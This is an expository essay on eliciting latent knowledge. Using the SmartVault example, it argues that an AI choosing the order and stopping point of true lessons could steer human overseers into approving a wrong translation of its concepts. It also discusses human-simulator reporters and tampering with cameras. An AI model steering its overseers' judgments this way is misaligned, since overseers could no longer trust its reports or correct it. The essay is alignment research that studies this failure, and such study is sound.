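# When an AI chooses the order in which people learn its concepts

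## What it means for an AI to teach a person its concepts

An advanced AI system may come to represent the world in a set of concepts, called its ontology, that no person has. This ontology could differ so much from ours that people cannot check the AI's reports even about ordinary matters, such as whether a room is empty. This is part of the larger problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get an AI to report what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check. One proposal is to teach people the AI's concepts and then ask them which translation into ordinary human terms is correct. But if the AI picks the lessons and their order, it may be able to lead people to approve a translation that serves the AI, even if every lesson is true.

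### The SmartVault

The usual example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI runs the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators. The AI's core is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. People judge which predicted videos look good. Another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks an action sequence whose predicted video scores well.

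People can follow simple plans, but some plans involve so many actuators that nobody can tell what they do, and people can then judge them only by the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or hacks the camera can produce the same reassuring video as a plan that protects the diamond. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them because a capable enough planner may fool those too.

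The missing information is still somewhere in the predictor. If it correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera, something in its computation must track the tampering. In the ELK literature, a system "knows" a fact, roughly, when some feature of its computation varies with the fact and improves its predictions. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives a more everyday example, in which an AI predicts a merger announcement because it has inferred that the executives have been in talks for a month, and its user would like to hear about the talks.

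One could ask the predictor directly. Christiano and colleagues attach a second output to it, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases where people know the answer. A weak AI runs the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and visible, and people label what happened. They then hope that the reporter will keep answering honestly when the plans get too complicated for them to follow. There is some reason to expect this, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening, and putting that into words may be the most natural thing for a reporter to learn.

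To see how it could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each model the world with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. The two nets have different variables. A *direct translator* computes the human's variables from the predictor's. For example, the predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human has one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country". The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

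An earlier post that the 2021 report superseded, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, puts this in symbols. Let $S'$ be the set of histories of the world that the AI's model can describe, and $S$ the set that the human's model can describe. $P'$ and $P$ are the probabilities that each model gives to its histories, and $O'$ and $O$ say what observations each history would produce. A translation is a map $c$ from $S'$ to $S$. For a question $q$ and observations $\omega$, the direct translator computes

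$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; c(P'(s' \mid O'(s')=\omega))\big)$$

and the human simulator computes

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s)=\omega)\big).$$

The human simulator's formula maps the AI's model to the human's only through the video, without using $c$. In one history, a cat is really in the room, and in another, a hacked camera plays a film of a cat. The intended $c$ maps the first to "real cat" and the second to "hacked camera", but the route through the video maps both to "real cat" because the footage is the same.

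On the training data the two reporters give identical answers. People understood those cases, so what happened and what a person would believe happened are the same thing there, and a training procedure that sees only the answers has no reason to prefer one reporter to the other. If the labellers ever slip, the human simulator actually does better, because it copies the slip. It may also be the simpler thing to learn: it needs only a model of the human, while the direct translator needs $c$, which could be enormously complicated when the two ontologies are far apart. (The post's author admits that this comparison of complexity is shaky.)

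*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy that works through feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers cannot make the reward depend on whether the sun shone. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so such training could still produce honest agents most of the time. It also does not cover methods that look inside the system.

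### Three attempts at better data

Better labels might separate the two reporters where these cannot. Christiano and colleagues try three ways of getting them. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject each one as soon as they can describe a plausible case where it fails.

Suppose a trusted person operates the vault by hand and tries to fool people who are watching. Afterwards the operator, rather than a watcher, labels what happened. The camera might have a hundred software vulnerabilities that a human could think of. The operator thinks of three and builds her plan around one of them. The watcher thinks of three others, finds no sign of them and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that simulates the watcher now gets training questions wrong, and the direct translator does better. But a more thorough simulator can also match the operator's labels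 by checking all hundred vulnerabilities, since a human could understand each one. It goes wrong only later, when the AI finds an attack that is beyond human understanding, perhaps one that uses an unknown fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory.

The natural reply is to extend human understanding. AI assistants could help people form hypotheses, run experiments and learn new things, which the report groups together as "doing science", and the operator could then stage attacks that no unaided person would have thought of. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, though they also say there may be no viable way to train such assistants safely. Even with honest assistants, this approach may take too much computation. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters bit by bit to reduce its errors, arrived at the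 predictor's model because that model predicts well, and there is no reason why human science should reach the same knowledge with the same effort. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a system able to explain why a given protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that uses only a little more computation than the unsafe vault, so that nobody has an economic reason to build the unsafe one. Within that budget, human science may never catch up with the predictor. A reporter that simulates the best-informed human the budget allows would then pass every test and still miss attacks beyond that human's understanding.

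Imitative generalization is a speculative scheme for giving people a better model, so that they do not have to find it themselves. It trains an AI to predict how a human, with AI assistance, would forecast events after adopting a given change to their Bayes net. It then searches for the change that makes those forecasts most accurate, penalizing changes that humans find improbable. The human adopts the resulting net, uses it to run the vault and labels the results. If this worked, the person writing the labels would have the best model that the available computation could find, and a simulator of a less informed human would no longer fit the labels.

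The hope is that the search will add to the human's net, for instance with a better account of transistors, and leave the meanings of "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. This isn't guaranteed, because the search selects for accurate predictions of video, and the net that predicts best may have no variable for diamonds. It may also keep the variable but change its meaning, which Christiano and colleagues consider just as bad, and worse if the human doesn't notice. A person who has adopted such a net can predict the next stretch of video very accurately but cannot say whether the diamond is in the room.

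An AI's model of the world may not match a human's, a problem called ontology mismatch. In its announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center described the core difficulty as learning to map between the two models. The textbook example is an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that real mismatches will be so clean. An AI might instead forecast social events from principles that never refer to what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI's variables are neither finer nor coarser versions of ours and a person might not recognise them as abstractions at all. One can at least imagine writing down a translation between atoms and objects, but for a messy mismatch it is hard to see what one would have besides somebody's judgment that a proposed translation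 is right.

### The taught human's verdict

Christiano and colleagues still see a way forward. People could not have discovered the new net by ordinary science, but they can now watch how it makes its predictions. They compare this to aliens who simulate our universe handing us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a renderer that turns the simulation into video of ourselves walking around and talking. Working out the rules from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, finding the parts that correspond to everyday things might take a few years, and the right correspondence might "click into place" when someone hit on it. If people could recognise it, they could train the reporter by rewarding it for translations they judge to be correct.

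A *taught human* is a person who has learned the AI's concepts in this way, and her *verdict* is her judgment of whether a proposed translation is correct. She has both nets, so she is better placed to judge than someone who has merely swapped one for the other. She still has the old concept "diamond" and can now look for it among the new variables.

Her verdict, unlike the labels in the earlier schemes, cannot be checked against a known fact. The operator who hacked the camera knew what she had done, so her label was either right or wrong, but there is no comparable record for a translation. Christiano and colleagues say they cannot precisely specify what the translating functions should be, or even why one should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that both nets make good predictions because both correspond to the same reality, so a translation should go from the AI's net to reality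 and from there to the human's. Nobody can carry out that calculation, and easy cases do not help because the human simulator passes them too. In practice, then, the verdict is the standard of correctness, and if taught humans approve a human simulator, training will produce one. This is true even of the plainest questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, which are the only ones Christiano and colleagues set out to answer, in what they call narrow elicitation.

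They present this as a starting point rather than a solution. They want an account of *how* people would recognise the right correspondence for any net. They do not expect there to be time to run the procedure, and aim only to convince themselves that a team of people could run it given long enough. But even when the teaching happens only in a thought experiment, anyone who asks what the taught humans would say has to assume something about what those humans learned along the way.

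### Curriculum and steering

Nobody could take in a model like this whole. Christiano and colleagues at one point imagine a net with $10^{13}$ variables, and a person who looked at one variable a second without ever sleeping would need more than 300,000 years to get through it. What a taught human knows therefore depends on her *curriculum*: which lessons she gets, in what order, and when the teaching stops. (Her *learning path* is the sequence of lessons that she actually went through.)

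Suppose the vault's model has some variables that track the diamond and others that track the diamond's image on the screen. On ordinary days the two sets of variables change together, but they differ on a day when someone hacks the camera. The selection of lessons determines whether the learner ever studies such a day. The order determines whether she studies it before or after she has decided which variables mean "diamond", and the stopping point determines whether someone asks for her verdict before she reaches that lesson. Each lesson can be completely accurate whichever way these choices are made.

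Several parties could choose the lessons and their order. The learner could choose by asking questions, but she can only ask about things she already has some inkling of. Developers could write a syllabus in advance, but to plan a good one they would need much of the understanding that the course is meant to provide. AI assistants are an obvious choice, and Christiano and colleagues already rely on them for changes to the human's net that are too large for a person to process in a reasonable time. The AI under study could also do the teaching. In the 2021 scenario, people study its model with their assistants, but they could easily let the AI explain the model itself, and might be tempted to if nobody else can do it as easily.

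A teacher could choose the order of the lessons, but the order could also be random or follow the sequence in which the predictor computes its variables. Teaching could stop at a deadline, when a budget runs out, or when the learner feels sure. A teacher that decides when she is ready also decides when she gives her verdict. Different parties can make these decisions. For example, overseers might choose the lessons and let the AI order them.

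*Steering* means choosing a curriculum because of the verdict it will produce. The closest discussion in the 2021 report is an appendix on subtle manipulation. In its example, a brilliant marketer carefully picks a ten-second advertisement to get as many paperclips made as possible. Five years after watching it, a viewer decides that paperclips are great, devotes himself to making them, and finds nothing wrong with his reasoning when he reviews it. The sign of trouble is that if he had seen almost any other advertisement, he would have thought a world full of paperclips a pretty bad outcome. Christiano and colleagues observe that this kind of manipulation is rare by default, because it happens only when someone selects their actions very carefully.

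The marketer intends the result, but steering does not require intent. Suppose developers reward a teaching system whenever the people it has taught approve the translation it proposes. Training will then favour lesson sequences that tend to end in approval, whether because they explain the model well or because they don't cover the hacked camera until after the verdict. The system need not represent the learner as deceived. The SmartVault's search already works like this. It keeps plans whose videos look good, including plans that hack the camera, though nothing in the search aims to fool anyone. Steering differs in that the selected behaviour influences the learner instead of the camera.

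By the same definition, a muddled course that accidentally leads a learner to the wrong verdict is bad teaching, not steering, because the verdict played no part in the choice of lessons. A teacher that has the right translation and arranges the lessons so that people will accept it is steering, even though the verdict is true. Imitative generalization heavily optimises the accuracy of people's predictions, which is not steering, but it would become steering if its score also counted whether people approved the translation.

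## The argument that whoever sets the curriculum can decide the verdict

Steering is a danger only if the curriculum can change the verdict and a teacher can exploit that. Christiano and colleagues do not argue that the curriculum can change the verdict, and they never discuss the order in which taught humans would learn things. But anyone who applies their method for finding a proposal's weak points to "teach people the AI's concepts and ask them" will soon find that the choice of lessons is one.

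### The builder and the breaker

The method is a game for two players. The builder proposes a training strategy meant to produce an honest reporter. The breaker responds with a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail, described in just enough detail to settle how the predictor and the people in it reason. The builder says which reporter he hopes to get in that world, and the breaker describes a bad one that training could produce instead. The builder can then object by demanding more details, looking for a contradiction in them, or arguing that training would find the good reporter. If the objection succeeds, the breaker needs another test case. If it fails, the builder needs another strategy. The breaker defeated all three attempts to get better data for the SmartVault in this way.

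The breaker doesn't have to show that her test case is likely. Nobody expects a real AI to reason by inference in one large Bayes net, but one could do so without contradicting logic or physics, so a strategy that fails in that case loses. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the method, points out that the game aims for a strategy that works in the worst case, so the builder cannot dismiss a counterexample for being improbable. Christiano and colleagues set this standard because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. This approach is also fast, since researchers can go through many strategies on paper in the time it takes to build and test one.

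The breaker's example must also follow rules. The AI must understand the question, give an unambiguously wrong answer, and know that the answer is wrong. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one has clearly committed a robbery. If someone replaced the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, people could argue about what to call it, so the breaker shouldn't use that example.

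A strategy can lose this game and still work well in practice. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center said that it could describe a situation where each strategy it had thought of so far would fail, but that these situations may or may not come up. The builder can also make the more modest claim that failure is improbable, but has to defend it.

### A round on teaching people and asking them

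Suppose the builder proposes to train the reporter on the verdicts of taught humans, with an AI picking their lessons.

He can defend the choice of judge by arguing that no other judge could earn more trust than well-informed people. One proposal in *ELK Thought Dump*, an essay on the philosophy behind the problem, is a reporter that answers each question as people would after perfect inference from the full record of the predictor's computation. The essay concedes that this is a bit absurd, since it amounts to asking people, with AI help, to look at the predictor and see what they can figure out. But if some other reporter would do better, and people could discover this by thinking for long enough, they would take its advice into account in their own answer. If they could never discover that it was better, they would never have a good reason to trust it.

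The breaker can accept all of this and ask how the people became well-informed. Manipulating the humans is such a common move in the game that *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* says any robust safety plan should rule it out with confidence. The breaker's test case here is a constructed example, and it extends the game beyond what Christiano and colleagues describe.

Suppose the predictor's net has two groups of variables for solid objects. The *pattern variables* track whether an arrangement of matter persists in one place from moment to moment. The *history variables* track what caused the arrangement to be there. On ordinary days the two groups agree, because nobody touches the diamond and its pattern persists. Then a thief's machine replaces the diamond on the pedestal with an identical stone within a few thousandths of a second. The pattern variables hardly change, but the history variables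 record the swap. The proposed translation of "this is the same diamond" is "the pattern on the pedestal has persisted".

The learner gets two lessons, both true, before she judges it. In one, she learns that the net represents objects as persisting patterns. She looks at a candle flame, a river and her own body, which all remain the same thing while their matter changes, and she sees how well the pattern variables predict the video. In the other, she learns that the net also records where each pattern came from, and that a pattern can persist either because nothing happened to it or because something replaced it with a copy.

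If she learns about patterns first, she has already decided which variables mean "same diamond" by the time she hears about histories. She treats the histories as extra detail about how a pattern continues, and accepts the translation. By her standard, the stone on the pedestal is "the same", so the reporter can say that nothing is wrong. If she learns about histories first, she connects "same diamond" with an unbroken history. The later lesson on patterns gives her a useful clue to sameness, but a good copy would also fit the pattern, so she rejects the translation. In both cases, she has heard the same sentences and can predict the next stretch of video equally well.

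This counts as a failure under the rules of the game. Christiano and colleagues discuss a chair that someone secretly replaces with an identical one, and consider it unambiguously wrong to say that the chair looks the same because it has been there all along. The same applies to the diamond, and the predictor has the information about the swap because its history variables record it. The reporter that wins approval reads the predictor's own variables, so it isn't a human simulator, but it reads the wrong variables.

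In a footnote about imitative generalization, the 2021 report warns that a concept may keep its name while its meaning changes. The footnote isn't about teaching, but the learner in the example who starts with patterns goes through something similar. She still says "the same diamond" but no longer means what she meant before the course. If she doesn't notice the change, she has no reason to object.

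The builder can object that she knows about the swap, so one could ask her a plainer question, such as whether anyone took a stone out of the vault. This is a good reply to this example, because the breaker would then need lessons that shift the meaning of "took" or "out of", and it is not obvious that the breaker could find any.

### The three premises

The swapped diamond shows what the danger would look like, but it is no evidence that real people would behave like the two learners. The general argument needs three premises, which again are an extension of the 2021 report:

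1. Verdicts depend on the learning path. Some orders of the same true lessons lead a learner to approve a wrong translation, and other orders lead her to reject it.
2. The teacher can predict, better than chance, which orders lead to which verdict.
3. Something selects curricula by the verdict they produce.

If all three hold without exception, the verdict reflects whatever does the selecting, and it no longer matters whether the translation is correct. Any of the three could be false.

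Path dependence, as the first premise is called, fails for a perfect reasoner. Let $h$ be the hypothesis that a translation is correct, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be what she learns in two lessons. After both lessons her probability for $h$ is

$$P(h \mid e_1, e_2) = \frac{P(h, e_1, e_2)}{P(e_1, e_2)} = P(h \mid e_2, e_1),$$

because "$e_1$ and $e_2$" is the same statement as "$e_2$ and $e_1$". So the reporter in *ELK Thought Dump*, which assumes perfect inference from the whole record, is safe from steering by order alone. (A teacher could still mislead a perfect reasoner by leaving lessons out, if she didn't allow for that.) The formula assumes, though, that the learner had all the hypotheses in mind from the start and needed only to adjust their probabilities. A lesson in an alien ontology gives her hypotheses that she could not have formulated before, and the formula has nothing to say about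 which old word she will attach to a new variable. Whether order matters to actual people is a question for experiments on how they form concepts.

Christiano and colleagues unintentionally provide some support for the second premise. They suggest training an AI critic to point out how a person's answer might be wrong, and expect this to be fairly easy for a system that can predict events, human judgments and the truth. Imitative generalization likewise depends on predicting what people will forecast once they have adopted a new net. A system with both abilities already has a model of how people reason and of how learning changes their predictions. It would still have to predict how the order of lessons affects people, which could be much harder. Two people may react differently to the same lesson, and a learner who interrupts with a question changes the planned sequence. Experiments with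 teachers that try to mislead their learners can show how much these differences protect people.

The third premise is false whenever the order is set without regard to the verdict, for example by a fixed syllabus or a random draw. A wrong verdict would then result from bad luck rather than steering.

This is also the premise that the 2021 report comes closest to ruling out. Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants describe their results honestly, so a breaker who made them lie would be contradicting an assumption that both players have accepted. But that assumption covers only what an assistant says, so an assistant could describe every result correctly and still have learned to present the results in whichever order gets the most agreement.

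The authors are concerned with more than whether an assistant's statements are true. They note that a sufficiently sophisticated AI may be able to make a person uncertain under arbitrary conditions, and they hope to prevent this kind of manipulation by building each generation of assistants with the help of an earlier, aligned one. If this safeguard also covered the choice of lessons, the third premise would fail in their scenario. They don't say whether it does, and people checking assistants for false statements could easily overlook the order of lessons.

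People can't yet trust the AI to tell them whether it has steered them, because the reporter that would answer is what they are trying to train. Even a fully trained reporter might not help. Christiano and colleagues concede that the kind of elicitation they aim for would not let people tell random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons they don't understand. They want to deal with subtle manipulation by other means.

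### How well the teacher would have to predict

A teacher can have some influence even if the premises don't hold perfectly, and a calculation with invented figures gives an idea of how much. A teacher can arrange a course of ten lessons in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ orders. If one order in 10,000 leads to the bad verdict, about 363 orders are bad. That condition is demanding. If the bad verdict required four particular lessons to come first in a particular sequence, one order in 5,040 would meet it, and with five such lessons, one in 30,240 would. At the other extreme, only the relative order of two lessons matters in the swapped diamond, so half of all orders are bad, and a teacher who shuffled the lessons would mislead about half the learners.

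With one bad order in 10,000, a teacher who picks at random has a 0.01% chance of choosing a bad one. A teacher who can perfectly predict the result of each order can always choose a bad one, because any of the 363 bad orders will do.

Now consider an imperfect predictor, which recognises 90% of the bad orders but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. It flags about 327 bad orders and about 36,000 harmless ones. If the teacher uses one of the flagged orders, the chance that it is bad is

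$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0089,$$

or about 0.9%. That is some 89 times better than chance, and it still fails more than 99 times in 100.

| Share of orders that are bad | Bad orders recognised | False alarms | Chance of the bad verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | random choice | random choice | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 0.89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 0.94% |
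| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.01% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1% | 48% |

Recognising more of the bad orders hardly helps the teacher. Its success depends mainly on how rarely it mistakes a harmless order for a bad one, and on how common bad orders are. If the teacher could also choose which ten of twenty lessons to give, it would have about 670 billion possible curricula, but with imperfect predictions it would do no better unless a larger share of them were bad.

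A 0.9% chance is small for one learner, but it matters more if the developers keep teaching new people until someone approves. With a hundred learners, each on a separately chosen path, the imperfect predictor gives the developers about a 59% chance of getting the bad verdict at least once, compared with 1% for random orders.

### Steering without a plan to deceive

Ordinary training on human approval could be enough to satisfy the third premise. The premise requires much less than a teacher that schemes to get the bad verdict, which is how the teacher has looked so far.

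When a teaching system earns its reward from learners' approval, nothing in the training compares the translation with the truth. This wouldn't always go wrong. If the correct translation were the easiest one to get approved, the same training would produce a good teacher. The trouble is that the correct translation may be enormously complicated, and some learners will lose the thread. Say 60% of them approve it after a careful course, while 90% approve the simple pattern translation if they learn about patterns first. Suppose also that each update of the system multiplies the share of each kind of course by its approval rate, and then rescales the shares to add up to one. The odds in favour of the misleading course then grow by a factor of $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$ with every update. If it starts as one course in 10,000, it makes up more than half of all courses after 23 updates and about 95% after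 30. (These figures are invented too, and the update rule is a simplification.)

Training can't reward the misleading course until it appears, and if it appears one time in 10,000, a batch of a thousand learners would contain no example of it about nine times out of ten. Human learners are slow and expensive, so a project that used only people might never begin to reward it. Developers would be tempted to use simulated learners instead, models that react to lessons roughly as people do. These would make it practical to try millions of courses. They would also largely establish the second premise, because a system that has practised on good simulations has in effect learned which orders lead to approval, without needing to make an explicit prediction about anyone.

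Friedl and colleagues draw a training environment as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Developers don't observe whether a translation is correct, just as they don't observe the sunshine in the paper's weather example, so no arrow can run directly from correctness to the reward. The reward has to depend on the evaluator's verdict instead. Friedl and colleagues concentrate on a single decision, the answer to a question. Adding a teacher to their diagram creates a second route to the reward, which runs from the choice of lessons through the learner's concepts to her verdict. This route lets the teacher change its evaluator, which a system that only answers questions can't do.

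The AI may not even have to convince the learner. To make training less sensitive to human error, Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing each answer with an alternative and penalising it only if a person finds it unambiguously worse. They accept that people will often be too unsure to judge, as long as a reasonable number of confident judgments remain. They propose this for ordinary questions, but if developers scored translations the same way, an AI whose course left the learner too confused to object would score as well as one whose course convinced her.

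## The view that the right translation will be recognised in any order

Someone can accept that a bad order confuses or slows learners and still expect them to reach the same verdict on a translation whatever the order. If that expectation is right, a teacher that chose the order could waste people's time but could not get them to approve a translation they would otherwise reject.

### Why a translation might click into place

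Christiano and colleagues hope that people would find the right correspondence obvious once they found it. The best reason to share this hope is that wrong translations are often visibly wrong. A substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has $26! \approx 4 \times 10^{26}$ possible keys, but a page of coded English has only one sensible reading. Solvers can begin with the most common letter or with the shortest words, and a bad start may slow them down, but they all reach the same reading.

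Translating an AI's net may be similar. In one example from the 2021 report, a direct translator checks for a diamond by testing whether the 38th and 187th variables in the predictor's net are equal. This works only if those two variables represent what the translator assumes, and many changes to the net would turn its answers into gibberish. A learner who matched the wrong variables to "diamond" should therefore soon get nonsensical answers and notice the mistake.

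Some wrong translations never produce nonsense. The human simulator reads only the actions and the video, so it gives plausible answers with any predictor that represents those two in the same way. People might still expose it by comparing pairs of nearly identical worlds, with obvious tampering in one and hidden tampering in the other. A reporter that mentions only the obvious tampering is probably simulating a human. Christiano and colleagues, who suggest this test, also expect that a bad reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent across cases.

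They write that relying on people to recognise the right translation effectively leaves them with the problem they started with. But they expect the translation to be relatively easy to pick out when the mismatch is clean, such as one between two levels of physics.

Christiano and colleagues also make simplifications that exclude the question of order. They assume that all humans have the same Bayes net and treat learning as a change from one net to another. Two people who had taken the same lessons would then have the same net, whatever the order. They doubt that these simplifications change anything material, but they accept that one could object by pointing to an important property of human learning that the model omits. Path dependence would be such a property.

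### What order does to an ideal reasoner

If a reasoner has all the hypotheses in mind from the start, the order of the lessons doesn't affect her final conclusion. Suppose a learner thinks a translation is as likely to be right as wrong, so her odds are 1:1. One lesson is four times as probable if the translation is right as if it is wrong, and another is half as probable. If she takes them in that order, her odds go to 4:1 and then to 2:1. In the other order, they go to 1:2 and then to 2:1.

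When an ideal reasoner works out the likelihood ratio for the second lesson, she has to take into account what she learned from the first. If both lessons describe the same experiment, whichever comes first might move her odds to 4:1, and the other will then add nothing. So even for her, how persuasive a lesson is can depend on when she hears it, although her final odds are the same in either order.

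The same thing happens with a long run of data. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture in economics, works through the case of a learner who doesn't know how biased a coin is. If her initial beliefs about the bias follow a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the probability she gives to one particular sequence of $n$ flips with $k$ heads is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{B(\alpha+k,\;\beta+n-k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

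where $B$ is the beta function. Only the number of heads appears in the formula, so she draws the same conclusion whether the heads came early or late.

### Learners who have already drifted apart

Now suppose that two learners took different early lessons, came away with different beliefs, and from then on see the same data. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 gives conditions under which the early difference wears off. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the probabilities that the two learners give to infinite sequences of observations, and suppose that $Q$ gives probability zero to every event to which $P$ gives probability zero. After $n$ observations, let

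$$d_n = \sup_A \big|P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\big|,$$

where $A$ ranges over all events in the future. This is the largest disagreement the two still have about anything they might yet observe. By the theorem, $d_n$ goes to zero with probability one according to $Q$. If the condition holds in both directions, both learners can expect to converge. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, put the condition more plainly: the two must agree on what events are possible.

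This is the best mathematical support for the view that order affects only the speed of learning, but convergence can be slow. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who starts out giving heads an 11% chance and an optimist who gives it 89%, and shows both of them 600 flips of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. By then they differ by only about one percentage point on the next flip, but $d_n$ is still 0.23. It falls roughly with the square root of the number of flips, so getting it down to 0.01 would take about 340,000 flips. (Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover this coin, because both learners give probability zero to a bias of exactly 65%. A different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, guarantees that they converge.)

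Two learners may also never converge, because if each is certain of something the other has ruled out, $d_n$ can stay at its maximum of 1 forever. This may happen to a learner whose first lessons left her completely certain that the pattern variables mean "same diamond", since no later lesson can raise the probability of any other meaning above zero.

The larger problem is that the theorem concerns predictions of observations, and rival translations can agree on all of those. The learner who identifies the diamond by its pattern and the learner who identifies it by its history have both studied the same net, so they predict the same video. Every frame therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1:1 between the two translations. If one learner starts at 9:1 in favour of the pattern translation and the other at 1:9, their odds will be the same after a million hours of footage. For them to agree on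 a translation, the lessons must include something on which the translations disagree, such as a case that people can describe in ordinary words because they already know what happened.

### Stopping before the end

Even with fixed hypotheses and the right sort of data, an ideal reasoner ends up in the same place only if she gets all of the data. Suppose a teacher has a record of 100 flips of a fair coin, 50 of them heads, and shows the heads first. The learner thinks that the coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, starts at 1:1, and believes she is seeing the flips as they happened. After 20 heads, her odds in favour of the biased coin are

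$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.5}\right)^{20} = 1.6^{20} \approx 12{,}000.$$

If the teacher shows her every flip, her odds will be about 4.9 billion to one in favour of the fair coin, as they would be in any other order. But she favours the biased coin until the 76th flip, so the teacher can get the wrong verdict from her by stopping anywhere in the first 75, even though every flip it shows her is genuine.

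A learner who knows that the teacher shows heads first would instead ask how probable it is that the record contains at least 20 heads. This is nearly certain for either coin, so she learns almost nothing from seeing them. Good Bayesian reasoning therefore protects her only if she also knows, or at least suspects, how the teacher chose what to show.

A little suspicion goes a surprisingly long way. If she gives just a 1% chance to the possibility that the teacher shows heads first, and otherwise expects the flips in their original order, the odds after 20 heads are

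$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.8^{20} + 0.01}{0.99 \times 0.5^{20} + 0.01} \approx 2.1,$$

instead of 12,000. With a 10% chance they are about 1.1. The price is that 20 heads in a row from an honest teacher would not persuade her either. She also has to have thought of the right trick. A teacher that had learned its order from approval could be following a rule far less obvious than "heads first", and perhaps nobody would know what it was.

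Defenders of the view can reply that this shows only that courses should be complete. That would be good advice for a hundred coin flips, but nobody could finish a course on a net with $10^{13}$ variables. Every real course on such a net therefore stops early, and its order partly determines what it leaves out.

### Hypotheses that arrive late

When a learner acquires new hypotheses, philosophers and economists call it growing awareness. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it, reverse Bayesianism, under which the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses should stay the same when a new one is added. If a learner thought one hypothesis twice as likely as another, she should still think so after she hears of a third.

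A constructed example shows that order still matters under this rule. A learner is looking for the variables that mean "same diamond". She knows of two candidates, the image variables, which track the picture on the screen, and the pattern variables, and thinks them equally likely. One lesson introduces the history variables as a third candidate, and she gives any third candidate a third of her total probability. The other lesson describes an owner who refuses to accept a perfect copy of her stone. The probability of this refusal is 0.1 if "same diamond" means the same image, 0.2 if it means the same pattern, and 0.8 if it means the same history.

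| Order of the lessons | Image | Pattern | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| History variables first, then the owner | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| The owner first, then history variables | 22% | 44% | 33% |

In both orders, the learner obeys Karni and Vierø's rule and ends up thinking pattern twice as likely as image. But in the second order she hears about the owner before she has the idea that this case supports, so she never counts it in favour of the history translation and ends up favouring the pattern translation.

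She could correct this by reassessing how well each of the three candidates explains the owner's refusal, as though she had known of them all from the start. She would then reach 73% for history in either order. So a learner who remembers every case in full, and reconsiders them all whenever she acquires a concept, could still reach conclusions that don't depend on order. This would be hard for a person on a long course. She would also have to remember the case in neutral terms. If she remembers it as "an owner who was confused about her stone", she may see no reason to look at it again.

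The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson go further and deny that reverse Bayesianism is a general requirement of rationality, because a new concept can legitimately change how a person compares the old hypotheses. If they are right, even an ideal learner has no general rule to follow when a lesson gives her a new concept, and the argument from odds doesn't guarantee what she will end up believing.

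### When a lesson weighs more in one place than another

The odds argument also assumes that a lesson makes the learner certain of something. Often it only makes her more confident. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, known as Jeffrey conditioning. If an experience changes her probability for $E$ to $q$, her new probability for any hypothesis $H$ is

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = q\,P(H \mid E) + (1-q)\,P(H \mid \neg E).$$

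In this example, order seems to matter even for a perfectly rational learner. Suppose she thinks a proposed translation has a 20% chance of being right if someone tampered with the camera, and a 90% chance if no one did. One dim stretch of footage sets her probability of tampering at 80%, and another sets it at 30%. She ends up 69% confident in the translation if she sees the 30% footage last, but only 34% confident if she sees the 80% footage last.

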